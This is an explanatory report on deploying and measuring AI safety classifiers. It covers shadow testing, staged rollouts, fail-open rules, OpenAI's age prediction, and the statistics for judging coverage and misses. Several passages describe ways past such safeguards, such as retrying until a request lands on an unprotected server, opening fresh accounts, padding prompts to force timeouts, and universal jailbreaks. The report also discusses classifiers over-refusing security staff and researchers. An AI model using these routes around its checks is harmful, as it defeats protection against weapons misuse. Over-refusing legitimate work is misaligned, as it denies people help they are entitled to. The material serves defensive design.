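The newest design uses about a fortieth of the computing of the single exchange classifier, but it raises slightly more flags than the two designs before it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the design adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

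Anthropic gave its testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted a vulnerability as serious if it got useful answers to more than five. Testers found one vulnerability in the newest design, in 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. This is the lowest rate in the table, but it is based on a very small count. If vulnerabilities turned up at random at the oldest design's rate, testers would find one or none in that many attempts about 12% of the time. The figure is about 48% at the single exchange classifier's rate. The results support the claim that Anthropic cut costs without a large loss of protection, but they can't establish that the newest design is the strongest. Expert testers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks in the design just before the newest one, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

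The 0.38% and 0.05% figures measure different things, although the paper compares them directly and Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop. The 0.38% figure is the rise in refusals across 5,000 conversations from a classifier for chemical weapons alone. The 0.05% figure is the share of individual requests flagged over a month by a system that covers all four kinds of weapon. A conversation can contain many requests, so the same classifier would normally have a higher rate per conversation than per request.

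The paper's own figures for live traffic give a fairer comparison. The oldest design in the table, which Anthropic rebuilt for the study, refused 0.073% of requests, so 0.05% is a drop of about a third. This is still approximate because the two systems guarded different models. On the example service, the old design would refuse about 7,300 requests a day instead of the 38,000 implied by 0.38%, and the late update at the service's cloud partner would cause about 340 extra refusals a day instead of 4,900. However, when Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, and a drop from that rate to 0.05% would be larger than 87%.

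### What the flags mean for reviewers and penalties

Even if the classifier catches every harmful request, only 2% of the example service's 5,000 daily flags are correct. If it catches only half, the share falls to 1%. The share also depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful instead of 1 in 100,000, up to 20% of flags could be correct.

At three minutes each, reading all 5,000 flags would take 250 hours a day, the work of about 31 full-time reviewers. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. A sample of 200 flags would take ten hours and contain about four harmful requests at best. That would be enough to find the common causes of false positives but not to judge how well the classifier catches attacks.

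A stronger model could sort the flags first, though it would need to be very accurate. If it wrongly called 5% of the harmless flags harmful, it would pass on 245 harmless requests a day along with at most 100 harmful ones, so fewer than three in ten of the requests reviewers saw would be harmful. That is still a big improvement, and reviewers could read all 345 in about 17 hours.

Automatic penalties are much harder to justify than refusals. Refusing one request in 2,000 is a tolerable nuisance for most people, but closing an account after one flag would punish thousands of innocent users a day. If false flags were random, someone who sent 20 harmless requests a day for a month would have about a 26% chance of at least one flag. Requiring three flags would cut the chance to about 0.4%. But false flags would cluster on people such as microbiology students, who ask about dangerous organisms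 every week. Repeated flags are therefore a good reason for a person to review an account, as Anthropic's announcement suggested, but a poor reason to close it automatically.

### What shadow mode cannot show

People often try again when a classifier blocks their requests. In shadow mode, the classifier flags requests without blocking them, so users get an answer and have no reason to retry. If it flagged 5,000 requests a day in shadow mode, and blocking each one led to two rewordings that were also flagged, blocking mode would produce 15,000 flags a day. Some users would give up instead, but their number can't be measured from a shadow log.

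Blocking also changes the rest of the conversation. Suppose a student asks ten questions about nerve agents and the classifier flags every one. In shadow mode she reads every answer, and each question builds on the last. In blocking mode she might stop after the first refusal, or get an answer from a fallback model and ask something different. Only the first flag in a conversation is a good prediction of what blocking would do, so engineers should count flagged conversations as well as flagged requests.

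Attackers learn from blocks they can see, but a safeguard in shadow mode blocks nothing, so the attacks in its log are aimed at the defences already in place. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its first classifiers. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it together. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test made attacks easier than normal, since an automated grader showed participants when they had succeeded and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, a month of shadow traffic would not have shown how long the classifiers would hold up.

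Some faults appear only when a safeguard has to stop something. During Anthropic's earlier test of the prototype, Sharma and colleagues found that a bug let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A shadow log would have recorded those flags as successes.

Engineers can also time a classifier in shadow mode, but they can't see how users react to the delay. Uber's system has to approve a request before the agent starts and an answer before the user sees it, so users wait for both checks. Pal and colleagues aimed to keep 90% of checks under 100 milliseconds. In a load test on one processor, 90% finished within about 61 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 100 once traffic reached 30 requests a second. Engineers must also decide what happens to requests the classifier can't handle. At Uber, 2.1% of prompts were too long for the safeguard. In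 shadow mode such requests go through normally, but in blocking mode they must either fail or pass unchecked.

Shadow mode also blocks nothing while it runs. A month-long test on the example service would let about 3,000 harmful requests past the new classifier. This matters less if an older safeguard is still blocking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* says the model came with classifiers for the same kinds of weapon, so its users already had some protection before the December test. A company without an earlier classifier has good reason to keep the silent test short, perhaps a week, which covers weekday and weekend use. Staff can still act on any real attack they find while grading the flags.

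## Choosing who is covered first and how fast to widen

After the silent test, the company uses the classifier's feature flag to turn on blocking for some of its traffic. It has to choose which users get the safeguard first and how long the others wait. On the example service, a cautious one-week ramp could leave more than four in five harmful requests without the new classifier.

### Designing the flag

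A classifier's feature flag should control which version runs, on which routes, for what share of traffic, and whether a request the classifier flags is refused or answered by a fallback model. Recording needs its own switch, as Anthropic's eleven-month gap on contractor platforms showed. During a gradual rollout, a separate switch also lets engineers block flagged requests for 5% of accounts, only record them for the other 95%, and compare how often the classifier flags each group. A higher rate among the 5% would suggest that people are rewording refused requests.

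Each setting should change one thing, and an ordinary value should never turn a safeguard off. WSO2, which sells API management software, offers a content filter in which customers enter a severity threshold from 0 to 7 for each kind of content, or -1 to disable the check. This requires only one field, but mistyping 1 as -1 disables the check. A separate on/off switch would make that mistake less likely.

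A change can also affect settings that nobody meant to touch. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the update also accidentally shortened it at a third setting, which the company restored on February 4. This affected answer quality rather than a safeguard, but changing a flag shared by several classifiers could cause a similar error. A program that compares every setting before and after each change would catch such an error the same day.

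If a classifier starts blocking everyone's requests, the on-call engineer must be able to turn it off without waiting for approval. But that power would also let one careless or malicious employee remove protection from every deployment. One compromise is to let a single engineer turn off blocking for four hours, after which blocking resumes unless a second person has approved the change. Similarly, one engineer could widen coverage to the next step of an approved rollout, but skipping steps should require a second person's approval, because large services have gone down after a faulty setting reached every server at once.

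The change log should record who changed the flag, its old and new values, the reason, and how many requests a day the change affects. It should also record when the servers began to apply the new value, which may be hours after someone entered it. If an engineer switches on blocking for the cloud partner's route at noon, but the partner's servers don't load new settings until midnight, a log with only the noon time would overstate coverage by about 740,000 requests.

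Temporary settings need an end date. When an exemption expires, blocking should resume. When a ramp is overdue, its owner should get a daily alert, but the ramp should not widen automatically, because someone may have paused it after finding a fault. Once the ramp is complete, engineers should delete the percentage setting and keep only an emergency switch, so that nobody can later put the classifier back to 5% of traffic by mistake.

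### When the classifier doesn't answer

The flag also needs a rule for requests where the classifier times out or crashes. A service *fails open* if it lets these requests through and *fails closed* if it refuses them.

Suppose the example service's classifier times out on 0.1% of requests, or 10,000 a day. If the timeouts are random, failing open would let through about one harmful request every ten days. Failing closed would refuse all 10,000, twice as many as the classifier flags in a day, and nearly all of those refused would be harmless. For brief, random faults, failing open is usually the better choice.

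Attackers can cause some faults on purpose. If very long prompts make the classifier time out, someone can get a question about nerve agents past it every time by padding the question with 200 pages of a novel. The service should therefore block requests when the fault is one the sender can cause, such as an oversized prompt or an unreadable attachment. This could block many legitimate requests at a company like Uber, where overlong prompts are fairly common. Engineers there could split long prompts and check each part, although an attacker might then spread a harmful request across the parts.

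A complete outage is a harder case. The example service receives about 417,000 requests an hour, of which about four are harmful. Failing closed would shut down the whole service to stop those four. That would be absurd for a classifier that detects minor pranks, but it could be reasonable for one that detects requests for help with biological weapons. A company can often avoid the choice by sending requests to an older, less capable model until the classifier recovers. It can also keep the previous version of the classifier running on separate machines.

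WSO2's filter has separate error settings for requests and responses, which makes sense because the service can continue after the prompt check fails as long as it will still check the answer, but nothing else will stop a harmful answer if the answer check fails. If each check failed independently on 0.1% of requests and the service refused only when both failed, it would refuse ten requests a day. But the two checks often run on the same machines and would fail together. The answer check is also weaker by itself, as the food-flavouring attacks on Claude showed.

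Users should be able to tell whether content was blocked because the filter flagged it or because the filter failed. Microsoft's Azure cloud service returns an error when its content filter flags a prompt, and labels the response when the filter has removed part of the answer. A service that fails closed, blocking content when its filter doesn't return a result, should use a separate signal for those failures. Customers' software could then retry the request, and engineers wouldn't count the failure as a false positive.

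### Requests, accounts and regions

A ramp to 10% needs a rule for choosing the 10%. When releasing ordinary features and models, OpenAI has chosen by location, paid status and organisation. It piloted group chats in New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, gave GPT-5.1 to paying users before free ones, and first opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. A rule for a safeguard must also work when people try to avoid being covered.

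| Unit | What users notice | Quality of the comparison | What a blocked attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The same question may fail and then succeed | Good for single verdicts, poor for whole conversations | Send it again |
| Conversation | Consistent within one chat | Good, but one person may be in both groups | Open a new chat |
| Account | Consistent until the ramp reaches them | Good, and includes retries and complaints | Open another account |
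| Organisation | Colleagues get the same treatment | Noisy if a few customers send most of the traffic | Find access through another customer |
| Region | Nearly everyone in a country gets the same treatment | Poor, because languages and habits differ | Appear to be elsewhere, using a VPN |
| Route | Everyone using one product gets the same treatment | Poor, because app and API users ask for different things | Switch to another product |

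Assigning each request separately is the easiest method to build, but it suits a safeguard badly because attackers can retry. Suppose the classifier runs on 90% of the servers and each request goes to a server at random. An attacker who sends the same request ten times has a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, chance of reaching at least one server without the classifier. Even at 99% coverage, an automated attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance. A safeguard with a published coverage of 99% could therefore give almost no protection against a persistent attacker.

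If the company assigns whole accounts instead, an attacker whose account has the safeguard will meet it on every attempt, so retrying doesn't help. But 10% of accounts still lack the safeguard, so someone who opens ten accounts has the same 65% chance that at least one is unprotected. Account assignment works well only if new accounts are expensive or slow to get. Requiring a paid subscription or a phone check helps, and the company can also cover all new accounts from the first day.

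Engineers usually assign accounts by running each account's ID through a formula that turns it into a number from 0 to 99. When the rollout covers 5% of accounts, the classifier blocks requests from accounts numbered 0 to 4, and at 25% it blocks requests from those numbered 0 to 24. This way, no account loses the safeguard as the rollout widens. The formula should include a secret key, or attackers could work out which accounts aren't covered yet. It should also differ between safeguards so that the same 5% of users don't test every new classifier.

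Some requests have no account, so an account-based ramp needs a separate rule for them. OpenAI's release notes, for example, mention features for people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Covering all of this traffic at once is the safest option, because an anonymous attacker can start again freely. Assigning by organisation suits the API better, since the AI company often can't see which person made a request, but it makes the comparison less reliable. If 20 of the example service's 400 API customers were in the canary and one of them sent half of the canary's traffic, a change in that customer's product could look like an effect of the classifier.

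### Which users should go first

Many companies try new software on their own staff first. Employees report problems quickly and can look up why a request failed, so a few hours of staff use is a good way to catch crashes and confusing refusal messages. Staff use is a poor measure of how often a classifier wrongly blocks requests from the public, because the example service's staff tool gets only 1,000 requests a day and a programmer testing it won't ask the same questions as a worried parent or a chemistry student.

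Once staff are covered, the usual advice is to move next to wherever a failure would do the least harm. For a new checkout page, that could be a small market with few orders. Following this advice for a safeguard can leave the greatest danger until last, because the users who would suffer least from a fault are often the least likely to misuse the model.

Suppose the example service's harmful requests are no longer evenly spread. New free accounts send 10% of traffic and 60 of the 100 daily harmful requests. Older free accounts send 50% of traffic and 30 harmful requests, and paying customers send 40% of traffic and 10 harmful requests. The company adds one group a week, so everyone has the classifier from the start of the third week.

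| Order | Harmful requests without the safeguard, week 1 | Week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, older free accounts, new free accounts | 630 | 420 | 1,050 |
| New free accounts, older free accounts, paying customers | 280 | 70 | 350 |

Starting with the riskiest group leaves a third as many harmful requests unchecked. In this example, it also limits the damage from false positives, because the first step affects 10% of traffic instead of 40%. The real reduction in unchecked harmful requests would probably be smaller, since some attackers would buy a subscription or move to the API once the classifier blocked their free accounts.

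The two aims conflict when the riskiest traffic also contains the users who most need answers. Most of a biology classifier's true and false positives, for example, might come from people who ask detailed questions about viruses. The company can still start with this group, but it should first test the classifier on the group's traffic without blocking anything, and read a sample of the flags. It also needs a quick way to exempt legitimate laboratories. Otherwise it would have to choose between blocking many researchers and having the weakest safeguards against the most dangerous questions.

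### How long the ramp should take

Cloud providers have automated the gradual rollout of ordinary model updates. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes how customers can move all traffic to a new model at once, move a small portion (the canary) before the rest, or move it in equal steps. Alarms monitor the new version during a *baking period*, a set time before the old servers shut down, and the service can roll back automatically. These tools reduce the risk from a new version that is worse than the old one, but they don't account for the traffic that stays unprotected while a new safeguard is being rolled out.

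Suppose the example service turns on blocking for 1% of accounts for one day, 5% for the next two days and 25% for the next four, and then for everyone. Assume again that harmful requests are evenly spread. The traffic without the safeguard during that week is 0.99 × 1 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.89 days' worth, or 84% of the total, and it includes about 589 of the 700 harmful requests. Earlier safeguards may still stop some of these, and the new classifier wouldn't have caught all of them. If it catches half, it would have caught about 295 more harmful requests that week had it covered everyone from the start.

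The last stage contributes the most, 300 of the 589, even though coverage is highest then. Engineers learn little from those four days, because a surge of false positives would already have appeared at 1% coverage and misses would still be hard to count at 25%.

The table compares this ramp with some alternatives. Its last column shows how many harmless requests each plan would refuse in the first six hours if the classifier turned out to block 2% of all requests.

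| Plan | Harmful requests without the safeguard | Wrong refusals in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for one day, 5% for two, 25% for four | 589 | 500 |
| 25% for one day, 50% for two, 75% for four | 275 | 12,500 |
| 1% for six hours, 5% for eighteen hours, 25% for one day | 171 | 500 |
| 5% for one day | 95 | 2,500 |
| Everyone at once | 0 | 50,000 |

The two-day ramp starts as cautiously as the week-long one and leaves fewer than a third as many harmful requests unchecked. Six hours at 1% would include 25,000 requests. A classifier that flags 0.05% of requests would refuse about 12 of them, so 500 refusals would be a clear sign of a fault. The longer ramp could reveal faults that affect only weekend users or small groups, but a week-long silent test can find many of these without refusing anyone. After a good silent test, a two-day ramp seems a better default, and a company facing an active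 attack could reasonably switch on the classifier everywhere within hours.

If the model is new, the company can also withhold it from any account or route that doesn't yet have the safeguard. On the example service, no unprotected requests would then reach the new model during the week-long ramp. However, 58.9 million requests would have to wait or go to an older model, about 100,000 for every harmful request. Most users can tolerate an older model for a week, and companies often release models gradually anyway. When OpenAI opened Astra to its first organisations on September 3, 2026, it planned broader access over the following days. Controlling the model and its safeguard with the same flag would add little delay to a release like that.

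Withholding a model is much less attractive when people already use it. A hospital's software may depend on the model, and removing it for a week could do more harm than running it without the classifier. The company then has to accept some exposure, roll the safeguard out faster, or restrict only the most dangerous functions until the safeguard is in place.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI has introduced one large safeguard by account and region. The system estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 and, if so, applies stricter rules to the whole account. OpenAI announced the plan in September 2025, and its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the launch on January 20, 2026. Users who gave an age under 18 when they signed up already had extra protections, and the launch extended these to accounts that the system judged likely to belong to a minor. The launch covered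 ChatGPT's consumer plans, with the EU to follow "in the coming weeks" because of regional requirements.

Starting with teenagers who state their age is easy and produces few errors, but it misses those who lie about their age, who may be the most interested in what the safeguard blocks. The rollout started later in the EU for a legal reason, even though a 14-year-old in Paris needs the protections as much as one in Toronto. The announcement didn't include error rates or the percentage of accounts covered at each stage of the ramp, so outsiders can't calculate the exposure as they can for the example service.

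Applying the safeguard by account makes sense here because the system needs to observe someone over time. It uses the account's age, the user's stated age, when they are usually active and their patterns of use. A teenager can't escape the rules by repeating a question or opening a new chat, though they might open another account or borrow a parent's.

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says that the company would put users in the stricter under-18 version of ChatGPT when it was not confident about their age, and let adults prove their age to get out of it. This default protects more teenagers but also restricts more adults. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when age prediction launched, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). If 700 million of them were adults, misjudging 1% of those adults would affect 7 million people.

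TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who complained about being put in teen mode and worried that correcting the mistake would invade their privacy. They could restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside company that checks identities. This is quick, but an adult who refuses to be photographed stays under rules meant for children. The default is still defensible, because a misjudged adult loses access to some content and can usually get it back, while a teenager mistaken for an adult may see material about self-harm.

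In August 2026, OpenAI turned the extra protections into a fuller product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, automatically gets the teen version. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that this version bars the chatbot from using romantic language or terms of endearment and reminds users more often to take breaks. The worldwide rollout began on August 18, and OpenAI expected to finish within two weeks, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). That is fairly quick for a product of this size, but some teenagers still had to wait for the new rules after the company had announced them.

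By late November 2026, age prediction had become ongoing. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that a new estimate can move an adult's account into the teen version even after they have used the ordinary one for a long time. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. The verification service, Persona, may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries such as Italy, both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

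Correcting a wrong age estimate had also become less straightforward than OpenAI suggested in January, when it promised that misjudged users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. According to the help page, adults can still verify at any time if a new estimate has moved their account, but in other situations users have to check whether verification is available to them. A fault in the mobile apps was showing the option to people who couldn't use it. Anyone who verifies is exempt from further age prediction, which is fair to adults but means a teenager using a parent's verified account may never trigger the safeguard.

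The best public evidence about misses comes from Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families. Over a week, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in a reply, but the system never moved the accounts to the teen version.

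One test account still counted as an adult's after a week, even though its user kept saying they were 13. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that much of the group's testing may have taken place before its parental controls were fully active. OpenAI has disclosed that its alerts to parents can take several hours to start on newly linked accounts, but its objection doesn't explain this account's result. The test can't measure how often the system misses teenagers, because adults posing as teenagers may not reproduce the patterns of use that the system looks for. It does show that the safer default didn't apply to some accounts with obvious signs of a young user. OpenAI could fix that gap by letting a clear statement of age in a conversation trigger the teen version until the user verifies that they are an adult.

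## Deciding whether to extend a safeguard to more traffic

After each stage of the rollout, the company compares accounts that have the safeguard with accounts that don't. It then widens coverage, keeps it the same, or rolls the change back. The comparison reveals false positives much sooner than misses, so the company also needs results from deliberate attacks.

### What to compare

Engineers should compare the two groups over the same hours. Google warns against comparing a service before and after a change, because people use it differently on a Monday than at the weekend. *Canary Analysis*, a 2018 article on Google's automated system for comparing such groups, gives the test for ordinary software as whether the canary (the group that receives the change) is "meaningfully worse" than the control.

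A safeguard needs a different test, because a working classifier will block some requests and so make the canary look worse. A better test compares the number of requests blocked in the canary with the number the silent test predicted. If the silent test flagged 0.05% of requests, a 1% canary on the example service should block about 50 a day. Blocking 500 would suggest a fault, and blocking none would suggest that the classifier isn't running.

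| Measure | What a rise in the canary may mean | When to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and timeouts | The classifier is crashing or overloaded | Within minutes |
| Delay | Users are waiting for the classifier | Within hours, if they include a busy period |
| Refusals and fallbacks | The classifier is blocking harmless requests | Within hours |
| Flags | Users are rewording blocked requests | Within hours |
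| Retries | Blocked users still want an answer | After a day |
| Computing cost | The classifier or the retries use more than planned | After a day |
| Abandoned sessions | Users are giving up | After a week or more |
| Appeals | Users think the classifier was wrong | After several weeks |

Google advises choosing no more than about a dozen measures. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a first stage of a few hours to a day is long enough to notice a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, but not subtler changes. At Meta, engineers can set the company's checking system to skip a measure on the smallest canaries, where there is too little data for a conclusion (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026, *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*).

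A company should count refusals and fallbacks together, because the same flag can cause either one, depending on the route. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each fallback in a separate log entry, so outside testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. A company that counted only refusals would conclude that the classifier hardly affected Claude Code users.

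Abandoned sessions are harder to interpret because a nurse who gives up after a mistaken refusal looks the same in the data as an attacker whom the safeguard correctly stopped. Engineers can read a sample of these sessions, but they shouldn't decide whether to extend the safeguard based only on how many sessions were abandoned.

Some effects also arrive late, so an early comparison can be misleading. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) simulates a change that looked better at first because its benefits came sooner, although the old version produced more in the end. Similarly, users refused by a new classifier might stay longer than usual on the first day while they reword their questions, and the company would see only in the following weeks that some had stopped coming back.

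### How many requests the comparison needs

Suppose the example service already refuses 1.0% of requests, and the company wants to know if the new classifier has raised this to 1.38%. That is a rise of 0.38 percentage points, the same as Anthropic measured for an early classifier. The usual formula for the number of requests needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

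Here p₁ is the old refusal rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting both rises and falls. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.0138, the formula gives about 12,800 requests per group. A 1% canary on the example service receives about 4,170 requests an hour, so it would reach that number in about three hours.

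Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many requests, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates. With 5,000 requests in each group, the test would detect the rise to 1.38% about 42% of the time, so a small service could easily miss it.

The formula assumes that every request is independent, but requests from the same person are not. A microbiologist who gets one refusal will probably get several more that afternoon, so her 20 requests reveal less about the classifier than one request from each of 20 people. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, handle a similar problem at Meta, where the same users contribute data day after day, by calculating an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. Under their formula, m requests from one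 user are worth m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones if every pair has correlation r.

With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, each user's requests count as about 7 independent ones. The company then needs about 37,100 requests in each group instead of 12,800, and the 1% canary takes nine hours instead of three. The effect is much larger on the API. If one customer's software sends 1,000 requests with the same correlation, they count as about 10 independent ones.

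Engineers can measure the correlation with an A/A test, which compares two groups that both lack the safeguard. Perini and colleagues took their estimate from past A/A tests. Engineers can also count accounts instead of requests, for example by measuring the share of accounts with at least one refusal that day. This loses some detail but prevents one busy customer from distorting the result.

### Why live traffic can't measure misses

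The 1% canary receives 100,000 requests a day, but only about one of them is harmful. Even if a reviewer found it every day, the company would learn very slowly how often the safeguard misses harmful requests.

Statisticians use the *rule of three* for this situation. If a classifier misses a share p of harmful requests, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. So if the company sees no misses in n harmful requests, it can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n. To be this confident that the rate is below 1%, the company needs 300 harmful requests, or about 300 days. A single miss would extend this to roughly 470 days.

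Even showing that the classifier misses fewer than 10% of harmful requests would take a month at 1% coverage. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take 60 days at 5% coverage. It would take only three days with the classifier on for everyone, but by then the company would already have made the decision that the measurement was meant to inform. These figures are optimistic because nobody labels the harmful requests.

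Planted test requests avoid the wait, because the company can send 300 known attacks through canary accounts in a few minutes. If the classifier catches all of them, the same rule bounds its miss rate below 1% for attacks of that kind. The attacks must differ in more than wording. If they are 100 rewordings of each of three jailbreaks, the evidence is closer to three trials than to 300, and catching three out of three is compatible with a miss rate above 60%.

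The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a tool that could help decide how often to repeat each attack. The tool, described in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, ends a series of test runs once the estimated success rate is precise or has stopped changing. In AISI's trials, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. Testing could stop too early when successes are rare, so the tool requires more data when the estimated rate falls below 1%. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* explains that every test item remains available for further runs. For a classifier, the company could count each attack that gets through as a success and use most of its runs on the attacks that occasionally work.

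### What attacks by testers can show

Planted requests test the classifier against attacks that already exist. Red-teamers look for new ones, and their most useful finding is how much work those attacks take. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording how many harmful questions each tester gets answered per hour spent evading the safeguards. The developer then compares the effort required with the time real attackers would be willing to spend.

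In Anthropic's tests, for example, Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found four jailbreaks for the oldest classifier design in the study, after an average of 27 hours' work. Each jailbreak got answers to all eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. For the design that reads the whole exchange, testers found only one such jailbreak, and it took 100 hours. One jailbreak is too few for a reliable average, but the longer time is encouraging.

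These hours apply to live attackers only under certain conditions. Clymer and colleagues say that the test questions must resemble what real attackers want, and that the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in service. The testers need at least as much skill, money and motivation as the attackers, and the model must behave the same way in the test as it does for the public. The researchers' example attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, and they suggest paying testers large sums for success and choosing people with no shares in the company. If a paid expert needs 100 hours, most novices would probably need longer. The result is little evidence of how long a well-funded team of specialists would need.

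A red-team result also doesn't show what share of live attacks the classifier will catch. That depends on which attacks people try, and many more people will attack the safeguard once it is public. One of them may publish a method that anyone can copy, and the next attacker will then need minutes instead of 100 hours.

Results can also become outdated quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models for certain kinds of request, though the models were released only six months apart. AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which makes estimates based on human hours less reassuring. The company should repeat its attacks on each new version of the model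 or classifier, and keep testers working after the rollout ends.

Test results can also overstate the danger, because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other. An attacker who got past the classifier this way would receive worse advice. It therefore makes sense to grade the answers that testers obtain, but low grades are a poor reason to dismiss a successful attack, because the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

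### Checking until a result looks good

Engineers watching a live chart may want to widen coverage the first time it looks acceptable, but that can happen by chance. Suppose the classifier actually raises refusals from 1.0% to 1.38%, and the team has agreed to widen only if the rise is below 0.2 percentage points. With about 4,170 requests an hour in each group, the measured rise will fall below 0.2 points in about 22% of hours through random variation. The chance of widening within six hours is 78% if the team checks each hour separately and acts on the first good one, but about 3% if it checks once, using all six hours of data.

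Repeated checking can also cause false alarms. If the classifier has no effect on refusals, an ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference. Engineers who run that test ten times as the data accumulate have about a 19% chance of finding a difference at least once, and might roll back a good safeguard. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, called the standard calculations "wholly unreliable" for people who make decisions while watching a test. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation in which there was no real effect and researchers tested the data after every ten people, from 100 up to 2,500. The ordinary test produced far too many false alarms, while a test designed for continuous checking kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

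The accepted remedy for a test with a deadline is a *group sequential design*, in which the team schedules its checks in advance and requires stronger evidence at each one than it would for a single check. The simplest version divides the 5% allowance for false alarms equally among the checks. With three checks, each uses a 1.67% level, and the total chance of a false alarm can't exceed 5%. This design needs a larger sample, about 17,000 independent requests per group instead of the 12,800 that give a single check the same power.

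At each planned check, Perini and colleagues estimate the probability that the experiment's final result will pass. They launch the change early if the probability is high, abandon it if the probability is low, and otherwise continue the experiment. On about 2,000 past experiments at Meta, this method would have cut the average length from 14 days to about 8, with error rates in line with their targets.

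The guarantee holds only if people act on the result. If a team ignores a signal to abandon a change and keeps collecting data, the change has more chances to pass by luck. Perini and colleagues want software to carry out the decision automatically, with exceptions only for data problems that the team has defined beforehand.

Lindon and Kallus prefer methods that remain valid however often anyone checks the results, because engineers need to abort a bad canary release as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In a real software canary with devices split evenly between two versions, their method detected a rise in memory failures almost immediately. Perini and colleagues object that such methods are too cautious for a test with a deadline, since they reserve part of the error allowance for checks that will never happen. Both positions make sense for a safeguard rollout, because the decision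 to extend the safeguard can wait for a planned check, but an alarm for severe faults should run all the time.

### Averages that hide a group

A classifier for hacking requests can make a model useless to security staff while leaving nearly everyone else unaffected. Suppose security staff send 0.5% of the example service's requests, and the classifier raises their refusal rate from 2% to 40% without affecting anyone else. The overall refusal rate would rise only from 1.0% to 1.19%, which is within a limit of 0.2 percentage points. Once extended to all traffic, the classifier would refuse an extra 19,000 of the 50,000 requests that security staff send each day.

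Published averages can also hide harm to a small group of users. Anthropic has said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger a fallback in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. If penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, accounted for 1% of sessions and every one of those sessions triggered a fallback, they would add only one percentage point to that average. These figures for penetration testers are invented, but the testers are clearly exposed to fallbacks, because an Anthropic help page lists building exploits and attack tools among the requests that may fall back, and both are routine in their work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a paper on refusals that hinder people who defend computer systems, points out that many safety benchmarks treat every refusal as a good result, so a company that relied on those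 benchmarks would not see this harm.

Before the canary starts, the company should list the groups that the safeguard is most likely to harm and give each its own limit. For a biology classifier, these might include university laboratories, hospitals and biology students. The company can identify some of them by organisation and others by the subjects of their earlier conversations, where its privacy rules allow. It should use conversations from before the canary, because people may change what they ask once the classifier starts refusing them.

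Small groups can reveal only large effects. If requests were independent, detecting a rise from 2% to 10% among security staff would take about 135 requests in each group, which a 5% canary on the example service would collect in just over an hour. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 requests, or a day and a half. The real times would be longer, since a few heavy users may send most of a small group's requests.

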